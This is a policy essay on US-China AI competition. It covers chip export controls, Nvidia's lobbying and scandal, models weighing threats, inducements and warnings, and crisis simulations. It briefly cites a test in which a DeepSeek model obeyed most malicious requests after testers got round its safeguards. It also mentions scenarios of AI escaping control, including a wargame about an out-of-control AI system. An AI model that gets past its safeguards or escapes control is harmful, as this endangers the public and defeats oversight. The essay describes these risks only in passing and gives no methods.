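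American rhetoric can still affect the debate over AI safety inside China. In Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the technology policy scholar Samm Sacks recalls a meeting in Shanghai just as Washington published its 2025 AI Action Plan, which opens by describing a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said this made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. This is only one remark, but Washington would need those people's help if it wanted China to develop AI more carefully.

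### Who pays in the United States

American losses from technology threats fall on a few industries, which gives those industries a strong reason to organise. Some of the losses come from American controls and others from Chinese retaliation.

| Group | Example of a loss | How it resists |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designers | Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion in early 2025 after Washington blocked the H20 | Lobbies, and designs new chips that fall just within the rules |
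| Toolmakers | Applied Materials expected the Affiliates Rule to cost it $600 million in revenue in a year | Lobbies for foreign competitors to face the same limits |
| Soybean farmers | China, which bought $12.6 billion worth in 2024, ordered almost none from May 2025 until the Busan meeting | Press farm-state politicians for aid and a trade deal |
| Manufacturers | Carmakers ran short of magnets in spring 2025 | Warn the White House about factory closures |

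China can hurt American farmers, who have little to do with AI, at modest cost to itself because it can buy soybeans from Brazil instead. Retaliation by China and other trading partners cost American farmers about $27 billion in lost exports in 2018 and 2019, according to the US Department of Agriculture. The US government paid them large sums in compensation, and announced another $12 billion in aid in December 2025. The Busan deal committed China to buying 25 million tonnes of soybeans a year from 2026 to 2028. That is slightly less than it bought in 2024, so Washington used some of its leverage to recover sales that farmers had before the tariff fight.

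It is less clear whether politicians lost votes because of farmers' losses. Emily Blanchard, Chad Bown and Davin Chor found that in the 2018 congressional elections, Republicans lost support in counties exposed to foreign retaliation and gained none in counties that American tariffs protected. David Autor and colleagues found that in later elections, tariffs increased support for Trump in protected areas even though they did not create jobs there. Voters may accept losses in a dispute they support, at least when the government compensates them for part of those losses.

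Manufacturers can put pressure on a president without a public campaign, and a warning that a factory will close in a particular week is more effective than a complaint about lost profits. In May 2025 American carmakers and parts suppliers told the administration that a lack of magnets would soon force them to stop production lines. The administration made restoring the supply a priority in its talks with China the following month.

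### The fight over Nvidia's influence

Nvidia has resisted the controls more openly than any other company. Its general counsel, Tim Teter, helped direct a nearly $10.5 million lobbying effort to protect technology sales to China, partly through the Semiconductor Industry Association, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales*. The lobbying money was less than half a percent of Nvidia's licensed sales to China in the quarter that ended in October 2026. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reports that Nvidia and AMD were also asking the White House that autumn to remove or soften the chip provisions in the annual defence bill.

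Nvidia's methods antagonised people in Washington. AsiaOne's *Nvidia's rough-and-tumble reputation in Washington won't help it with lawmakers* (2026) draws on interviews with about a dozen lawmakers, congressional aides and experts who had found the company combative. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in 2025 that people who called themselves China hawks were unpatriotic. Sam Hammond, a policy analyst who had written about chips reaching China, said Nvidia called him to a meeting, complained to his boss and "tried to intimidate" him. A company representative replied that Nvidia had only wanted information so that it could investigate.

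The resentment turned into a scandal in November 2026, when reports alleged that Huang had had an affair with a Megaspeed executive whom American authorities suspect of working for Chinese intelligence. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) summarises a related New York Times report based on unnamed officials. According to that report, Teter contacted the Commerce Department's Megaspeed investigators in August 2025, saying he had permission from Jeffrey Kessler, and the Justice Department later took over the case at its own request. The Commerce Department says it acted "strictly by the book", and prosecutors have announced no charges. Both the administration and Nvidia's board have said they do not consider Huang a security risk.

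Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in mid-November and returned 11 days later. In *Jensen Huang Faces Congress. Can Washington Afford to Take Him On?*, Averre credits Trump with persuading the board to take him back. Nvidia's shares rose 31.5% on the news, and the S&P 500 rose 4.7%. Millions of Americans own Nvidia shares through their retirement accounts, so a politician who punishes the company also hurts voters, which protects Nvidia better than lobbying could.

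The scandal probably made it easier to issue the November rule, because by then delay would have looked like a favour to Nvidia. The rule came out just as Trump was leaving for a summit hosted by Xi (The Straits Times, *US to curb China's access to AI chips*, 2026), a time when a president would normally avoid angering his host.

Anthropic is one of several companies on the other side of the argument with an interest in the outcome. Defence contractors have used the Chinese threat to argue for larger military budgets. According to Transformer, other technology companies cite competition with China as a reason not to regulate AI at home. "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," Sacks says. Transformer is also connected to the dispute, because its main funder supported some of the research groups that influenced the original chip controls. None of this shows that the controls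 are wrong, but a government that listens mainly to companies will have trouble telling whether a threat serves the country or a business.

### The backlash against concessions

Offering a rival something can be as unpopular as threatening it. On 23 September 2026, during Xi's visit to Washington, three Democratic senators held a news conference to press Trump over his dealings with Xi, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* describes how many Republicans joined the campaign for tighter chip export controls after the Nvidia scandal broke.

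Huang testified before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. Hendrix (2026), *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, records the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, saying that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut". Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, accused Huang of increasing profits at the expense of national security and asked why the government had let him. The pressure is unlikely to fade soon, as MLex's *US scrutiny of Nvidia AI chip exports to continue despite Huang's resignation* reports that Democrats, who take control of both houses of Congress in January, are already investigating Nvidia's sales to China and the licences that allowed them.

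Most Americans support strict limits on selling advanced AI chips to China. In the Reagan Institute's *2026 Reagan National Defense Survey* (2026), conducted just after the November elections, 64% thought chip trade policy should put keeping China from a military advantage in AI first, while 24% preferred to let American companies sell their technology abroad. IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026) reports that 57% favoured strict limits on sales of the most advanced AI chips to China and 36% opposed them. The first question probably encouraged the stricter answer by setting a military danger against company sales. People might also feel differently if limits on chips led to a shortage of cars.

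Americans are also less confident about their country's position in AI than its computing power would justify. In July, *More Americans think China is world leader in AI, new survey reveals* (Seth, 2026) reported that more than a third of Americans surveyed by the Pew Research Center said China leads the world in AI. A politician who approves chip sales to China has to defend them to people who believe the United States is already behind.

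On the day Huang testified, Scott agreed to attach three export control bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. His was the last approval the bills needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). One of them would ban, for at least 18 months, sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which is one step above the H200. Congress had not voted on the package by early December.

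Rhodium Group estimates that strictly enforcing export controls and ending H200 sales would raise the American advantage in computing power over Chinese firms in 2027 from six times to twelve. If Trump instead let Chinese firms rent chips through large American cloud companies, the advantage would fall to between three and five times by 2030. Rhodium's analysts think the most likely result is an inconsistent policy between the two, because the White House fears Chinese retaliation and its technology advisers keep changing.

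A statutory ban on selling the chips would also make it harder for Washington to bargain with them. A president can reverse a licensing policy after a meeting with Xi, but he can't reverse a statute, so China would have more reason to believe the chips were out of reach and less reason to offer anything for them. If Beijing were willing to publish safety tests or admit inspectors in return for Blackwell chips, Trump would first have to persuade a hostile Congress to let him sell them.

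## How governments weigh the three

A government choosing between a threat, an inducement and a warning has to weigh the drawbacks of each against the chance that it will work. If Trump offered Beijing Blackwell chips, he would face a fight with Congress even if Beijing turned them down. Threats and warnings have drawbacks too, some of which arise only when they fail.

### A simple comparison

Let *V* be the value to the government of getting the rival to comply, and let *p* now stand for the chance that a threat achieves this. If the rival defies the threat, the government carries it out with probability *q*, at a cost of *F*, or backs down at a cost of *R*. The threat also costs *C* whatever happens, for example in strained alliances. On average it is worth

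*pV* − (1 − *p*) × (*qF* + (1 − *q*)*R*) − *C*

With an inducement, the government pays a price *B* only if the rival complies, which has a probability of *r*. The political cost of making the offer, *D*, comes either way. The inducement is worth

*r*(*V* − *B*) − *D*

A warning works with probability *w* and has a small cost, *E*, such as the risk of exposing an intelligence source. It is worth

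*wV* − *E*

The numbers in the table are illustrative and do not describe any real dispute.

| Instrument | Chance of compliance | Costs | Worth if *V* = 100 | Worth if *V* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | *p* = 30% | *F* = 80, *R* = 20, *C* = 10, with *q* = 50% | −15 | 255 |
| Inducement | *r* = 50% | *B* = 40, *D* = 5 | 25 | 475 |
| Warning | *w* = 15% | *E* = 1 | 14 | 149 |

If compliance is worth 100 to the government, the threat brings it an average gain of 30 from compliance, an average loss of 35 from defiance, and a further loss of 10 whether or not the rival complies. The net result is a loss of 15, so the government would do better to say nothing. The threat would break even if the chance of compliance were 40%, and would match the inducement at about 57%. Most published success rates for threats lie between 18% and 41%, although Pauly's more generous count for nuclear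 programmes reached 71%.

A government that commits itself fully to a threat (*q* = 100%) loses more when the rival defies it. With these numbers, full commitment helps only if it raises the chance of compliance from 30% to more than about 42%. Choosing a threat that does the government little harm to carry out can help more. If *F* were 10 instead of 80, the threat would be worth about 10 even with no change in the chance of compliance. China's rare earth licences had this advantage in 2025.

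When compliance is worth 1,000, the drawbacks of each option hardly matter. The threat would be worth as much as the inducement if it had a 51% chance of working, barely more than the inducement's 50%, so the government should choose whichever option is most likely to work. The threat is also now worth more than the warning, because it is twice as likely to work.

But high stakes usually change the other numbers too. A rival that also thinks advanced AI is worth 1,000 will be harder to frighten, and if *p* fell to 10% the threat would be worth only 45. Carrying out the threat might also mean war. With *p* at 30%, the threat becomes worthless once *F* reaches about 810, less than the value of what the government is trying to protect.

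### What the comparison leaves out

Some rivals would have complied without any threat, warning or inducement. If the chance of that were 10%, the value credited to each instrument would fall by 10, to −25 for the threat, 15 for the inducement and 4 for the warning. Governments rarely know this probability, and officials who made the threat or offer have an incentive to assume it is zero.

The comparison also leaves out later disputes. If a government backs down, its next threat will be harder to believe, so *R* should include the damage to later threats. A government that pays once may have to pay again, and three payments of 40 cost more than compliance worth 100.

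Governments often combine a threat with an inducement. If the downsides of the two simply add up, adding a threat to an inducement is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of compliance from 50% to more than 82%. Adding an inducement to a threat is easier to justify, because the chance has to rise only from 30% to about 45%. Governments therefore have good reason to add an inducement to a threat they have already made, but should be slow to add a threat to a reasonable inducement.

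An inducement may also do harm after the government has provided it. Suppose the government provides computing power, and there is a 30% chance that the rival later breaks the agreement and uses that power to do 100 worth of damage. Each successful bargain then causes an average of 30 in further losses, and the inducement is worth 10, less than the warning.

### Doubted resolve and feared hostility

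How likely each instrument is to work depends partly on what the rival has misunderstood. The rival may think the government will not act, or that the government intends to harm it however it behaves. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, explains that an honest government whose resolve is in doubt has to show how far its aims conflict with the rival's, while one that seems hostile has to show how far their aims are compatible.

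A threat can correct a rival's doubts about a government's resolve, but it makes a rival that fears hostility more afraid. Reassurance can calm a frightened rival, but it may convince a doubtful one that the government is unwilling to face a dispute. An inducement mainly changes what the rival gains by complying, though a generous one may also suggest that the government's aims are peaceful. A warning, if the rival believes it, can correct either mistaken doubts about resolve or mistaken fears of hostility, depending on its content.

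Yoder argues that reassurance is the harder task, partly because a state growing stronger may behave well only because others can still punish it. Its good behaviour today is therefore weak evidence of what it will do later. Growing strength makes its threats more credible, however, since a stronger state is more willing to fight.

The second reason is that a peaceful state usually has to make itself more vulnerable to prove its intentions, for instance by letting foreign inspectors into its data centres. A state that really means to fight can often show it while giving up little, because only a bluffer would regret the commitment. Many peaceful states will hesitate to accept the added vulnerability, so a hostile state can also refuse without revealing its hostility.

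Finally, a rival may not know which issue motivated a friendly act. If Washington shares information about an AI accident, Beijing cannot tell whether Washington wants better relations or only wants to avoid accidents while still trying to weaken China. When states negotiate over a disputed prize, they have more reason to be open about their priorities, because that helps them get what they want most.

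Reassurance is still useful when the rival is unsure about the other side's aims and could protect itself in ways that hurt the other side. Both are true of China, which can withhold rare earths or sabotage data centres. RAND has recommended that Washington use language that rejects absolute victory and accepts the legitimacy of the Chinese Communist Party. It also suggests declaring that both countries accept nuclear deterrence, and seeking agreements to limit cyber competition. A hostile American government could use the same friendly language, so Beijing would learn little from the language alone. A limit on cyber operations would be more convincing if both sides could check compliance, because a hostile government would give up more by accepting it than by using friendly language.

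After four years of controls, Beijing probably doubts Washington's promises more than its willingness to restrict chips. Another general threat would do little to make those promises more credible. But Washington has suspended new measures within weeks in return for minerals, so Beijing may well doubt that the next measure will last.

### Four approaches to a rival's AI

People who advise the American government disagree about which instrument should come first. Some favor denial, keeping computing power from China before negotiating over how it develops AI. Anthropic, which takes this view, cites an estimate that stronger restrictions would leave American companies with about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, says Nvidia's leading AI chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best and could be 17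 times as powerful by 2027.

Denial can also be defended on safety grounds. In Rhodium Group's summary of the argument, if AI that builds its own successors without human help is dangerous enough to justify speed limits on American laboratories, the United States can accept those limits only if China slows down too. Denial seems to offer a way to slow China without its consent. But the argument works only if Washington then slows its own companies, which would be much harder once they had a commanding lead to protect.

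The comparison above leaves out denial because it does not require the rival to comply. Its success depends on enforcement and on how fast the rival can replace what it has lost. The scope of denial also tends to grow. Asia Society describes how a policy once meant to guard a few technologies closely has widened to cover whole supply chains, including biotechnology and green technology. Each addition gives Beijing another reason to think the aim is to hold back China's economy as a whole.

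The second approach is to keep selling to China and use its dependence as leverage. The Cipher Brief describes conditional chip sales as a hedge by the White House, and reports critics' fear that American companies will finance the Chinese AI meant to replace them. Supporters answer that refusing to sell creates stronger competitors. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin, a technology specialist who worked in China for many years, recalls that officials called his friends in the Chinese chip industry the day after American restrictions began, offering money and help finding customers. He also says a Chinese food delivery company trained a very large model entirely on Huawei chips, using about 50,000.

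This evidence counts against a strategy of dependence as well as one of denial, because a government this keen on its own chip industry will not easily let itself become dependent again. Graylin puts more hope in joint safety work than in leverage.

A third group relies on deterrence, including the threats of sabotage behind MAIM. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as players in a prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation would give both the most economic growth, but each does better by sabotaging the other, so both choose sabotage. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated play or pre-emptive strikes to the model makes the rivalry worse. The result for repeated play is surprising, because players usually find it easier to cooperate when they can punish cheating later. The threat of punishment works less well if one breakthrough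 could end the contest first.

A government can practise deterrence without attacking a rival's projects. Frelinger and Mueller propose making the United States better able to survive a rival's breakthrough, rather than racing or trying to slow AI. This requires less information about foreign laboratories than sabotage does, but offers little protection if the rival loses control of a system that nobody can contain.

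### When agreement is the rational choice

Supporters of agreement first, such as Martin and Kelly, think each state would gain from mutual restraint. Root's model supports this view once it includes risks that build up for both countries, such as misuse or AI that escapes control. Another model from RAND weighs the benefits of being first against such risks. A small example shows the effect. Two states each choose to race or hold back, and in the last column every project that races causes both states an expected loss of 5 from accidents.

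| Choices | Payoffs if racing is safe | Payoffs with accident risk |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 6 each | 6 each |
| One races | 10 for the racer, 0 for the other | 5 for the racer, −5 for the other |
| Both race | 2 each | −8 each |

If racing is safe, each state gets more by racing, whatever the other does. The risk of an accident makes holding back the better choice for each, so neither has to threaten the other or trust it to hold back.

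The argument depends on how strongly the leaders believe in the danger. If they thought the expected harm from accidents at each project was 1 instead of 5, a state would get 9 by racing alone and only 6 by holding back, so both would race. The most useful tool for this approach may therefore be a warning that both sides can test. An inspection agreement would still help if one country's leaders were less worried than the other's.

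Opponents of a bargain doubt that China would keep its side. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP 2026) argues that China has accepted the benefits of trade agreements while using its power to stop partners from enforcing the obligations. It expects regulations, particularly those China proposes, to disadvantage the United States. The objection is a good reason to prefer agreements that do not rely on trust, though Washington's record on the Iran deal makes it awkward to treat bad faith as a purely Chinese problem.

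China's rules give some support to both views. Graylin says the country's internet regulator has checked more than 700 models before release, and that Chinese developers can be liable for harm. A demand for testing would therefore be somewhat familiar to Beijing. However, the checks also cover political messages. Anthropic also cites an American government test in which a DeepSeek model obeyed 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. An agreement would need to specify what the tests measure, or both governments could claim to have complied while testing for different things.

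### Rhodium's two scenarios

The dispute between denial and dependence is partly about numbers. The table shows the American advantage in computing power over Chinese firms in two Rhodium Group scenarios: controlled rentals through American cloud companies, and strict enforcement with no H200 sales.

| American policy | American advantage in 2027 | In 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | In 2030, if it grows quickly |
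|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled rentals | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict denial | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict denial looks much better for the United States in 2027. By 2030, the pace of Chinese production matters about as much as American policy. If production grows slowly under either policy, denial leaves the United States with a 17-fold advantage instead of a 5-fold one. If production grows quickly, denial only raises the advantage from 3-fold to 5-fold.

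Those comparisons assume that American policy does not affect how fast China builds chips, which critics of denial dispute. If strict controls caused the fast growth and rentals would have kept it slow, the advantage in 2030 would be fivefold under either policy, and denial would have gained only a few years. But Beijing's response to the H200 suggests that it would build up its own chip industry regardless, so this case, the most favourable to the critics, seems unlikely.

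A few years may still be valuable, depending on when advanced AI arrives. ICLE's *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* identifies timelines and predictions as the central issue in the dispute over chips. Someone who expects a decisive breakthrough in 2028 should care most about the 2027 column, while someone who expects gradual progress until 2040 should care more about which country then has the better chip industry.

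Computing power is also an imperfect measure of what either country can do. Chinese models have stayed within months of American ones despite having much less of it. A 12-fold advantage in computing power would not make American models 12 times as good, and it might not even double their lead in time. The advantage would matter more if AI systems took over AI research, because computing power would then limit how many automated researchers each country could run.

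Denial and dependence both need enforcement. A Chinese company that can rent chips from an unmonitored data centre has little reason to accept an American provider's conditions, so smuggling and uncontrolled rentals undermine both policies. Rhodium expects US policy to be inconsistent, which could cause the same resentment as denial while delaying China less.

### Agencies and summits

Governments rarely weigh the three as a single actor. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule that the Commerce Department issued, and Rhodium describes Bessent and others pressing Commerce to act against Megaspeed while Commerce delayed. Commerce has to balance enforcement against promoting American exports, but the Treasury's interest in stable markets would normally make the Treasury cautious too, so an official's department is only a rough guide to which of the three the official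 prefers.

Policy changes can also divide people who served the same president. Phenomenal World (2025) describes a letter to Commerce Secretary Lutnick in which security experts and officials from Trump's first term called renewed chip sales "a strategic misstep". Only months earlier, when the administration asked for advice on its AI strategy, no major technology company had dared to propose giving China access to leading American AI chips. A rival that reads about such disputes will find it hard to judge whether a threat or an offer will outlast the next change of advisers.

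Chinese policy is not always planned. According to Graylin, officials at first reprimanded DeepSeek's founder for releasing such a good model to everyone, then encouraged more releases when the world responded well. An American official who read the first release as a deliberate move by Beijing would have been mistaken, and might have threatened the Chinese government over a company's decision.

Summits can settle disputes that agencies cannot, because only the leaders can trade something one department wants for something another controls. But summits are a slow way to build anything technical. CNAS (2026) notes that Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. Six months later, officials were still setting up the channel for AI incidents.

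Leaders also have to weigh AI against everything else on their agenda. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, lists it as one topic among others for Xi's September visit. That makes bargains across issues possible, but a president who needs soybean sales before an election may give up something on AI to get them. Officials who care about safety therefore have some reason to keep routine technical talks separate from summits and involve leaders only to start the talks or rescue them.

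### What players did in simulated crises

Nobody has yet faced a rival on the verge of advanced AI, so researchers have used simulated crises. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a RAND exercise called Two Moonshots, in which participants played senior American officials advising the president. They first learned that China had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching human-level AI within 12 months. Then a leading American company said it had already reached what it considered human-level AI, and asked for government support.

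Participants saw the same intelligence, but their advice depended heavily on what they believed about the technology, and they recommended nearly opposite instruments. Those who thought the first country to develop advanced AI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even though it would bypass the government's usual procedures. They were also more willing to consider steps that could destabilise relations with China. Those who worried more about AI safety were prepared to give up some of the American advantage for an understanding with Beijing.

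Participants also wanted the government to be able to judge technical claims quickly. This ability would affect the choice more than further debate about resolve, because a false claim of a breakthrough could lead a government to make an unnecessary threat. The company that claimed a breakthrough in the exercise also wanted public support, so it was not a neutral source.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of another RAND exercise, Robot Insurgency. Players wanted incompatible responses depending on whom they blamed for the crisis. A foreign attack might call for retaliation, while an AI system out of control would call for seeking that same foreign government's help. Until the players knew the cause, any firm response risked making the crisis worse.

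Another game, Intelligence Rising, gives teams the roles of governments and companies competing to build advanced AI. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), the game's developers found that companies generally race each other and stress safety to governments while often neglecting it internally. In the game, governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying its system. Facilitators also concluded that disruption to chip supplies slows progress without stopping it, and makes the world less stable.

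TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a game in Paris with 12 players, including former officials and AI researchers. The American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. That link is plausible, but it was the moderator's judgement, so the game is not independent evidence that export bans make an invasion more likely.

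Exercises have other limits. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a wargame in which AI models played two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute. The states made nuclear demonstrations but avoided war, although earlier work had led League and Dawson to expect escalation. They warn that such games often have few runs, change several things at once and depend on the goals players receive. Many games with human players have the same problems. Simulations are better for identifying which beliefs drive a decision than for estimating how often real governments would choose war.

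### Which instrument to try first

Warning a rival before making an offer can save money. In the comparison with *V* at 100, suppose the warning works in 15% of cases, all involving rivals that would have accepted the offer anyway. In those cases the government gets compliance without paying 40 or suffering the political damage of an offer. Warning first, then making the offer if the warning fails, is worth about 31, compared with 25 for the offer alone.

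A government that makes an offer before a threat can also learn what kind of rival it faces. Suppose the rival is equally likely to be frightened or ambitious, and that a frightened rival would accept a generous offer 80% of the time but an ambitious one only 20%. If the rival refuses, the chance that it is ambitious rises from 50% to 80%, which strengthens the case for firmness. The government would have learned less by starting with a threat, because either kind of rival might have refused, the frightened one out of fear and the ambitious one out of confidence.

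A frightened rival has to be able to accept the offer safely. China's cool response to the H200 chips reveals little about its ambitions, because American officials had openly presented them as a way to make China dependent.

A government that leaves threats until last will probably face an unusually determined rival, one that has already ignored a warning and refused an offer. It may also run out of time. If the rival needs only a year to finish a project, six months spent on warnings and six on an offer leave no time for threats. One answer is to set the penalty at the start, as in Brundage's proposal to sell chips under safety standards and stop selling if the buyer breaks them. The rival then knows the terms before it decides, and the government does not have to start a new confrontation when it discovers cheating.

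Anthropic prefers securing a lead first and then engaging China. Beijing's alarm over Mythos partly supports this approach, because it helped bring China into talks. But Yoder's argument about growing power suggests that American promises will become less believable as the lead widens, just when Washington would want China to rely on them. In Stafford and Trager's model, too wide a gap can also rule out a bargain. Washington could reduce the problem by saying now what China would have to do for the controls to ease, and by easing some of them early if China complied, though this would make the lead smaller.

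Governments can also use different instruments on different issues at the same time, as Washington did in November when it restricted chips while setting up the incident channel. Yoder notes that a state may try to look unyielding on one issue and compatible on another. This works only if the rival can tell the issues apart, which is harder when Bessent speaks for the AI talks and his Treasury helps write the chip rules. Keeping export controls out of the safety talks, as MacCarthy and Schonander propose, would make the separation clearer. Chinese officials would then have less reason to think that an American warning about an AI accident was another move in the trade dispute, though Beijing could still close the channel in anger over chips.
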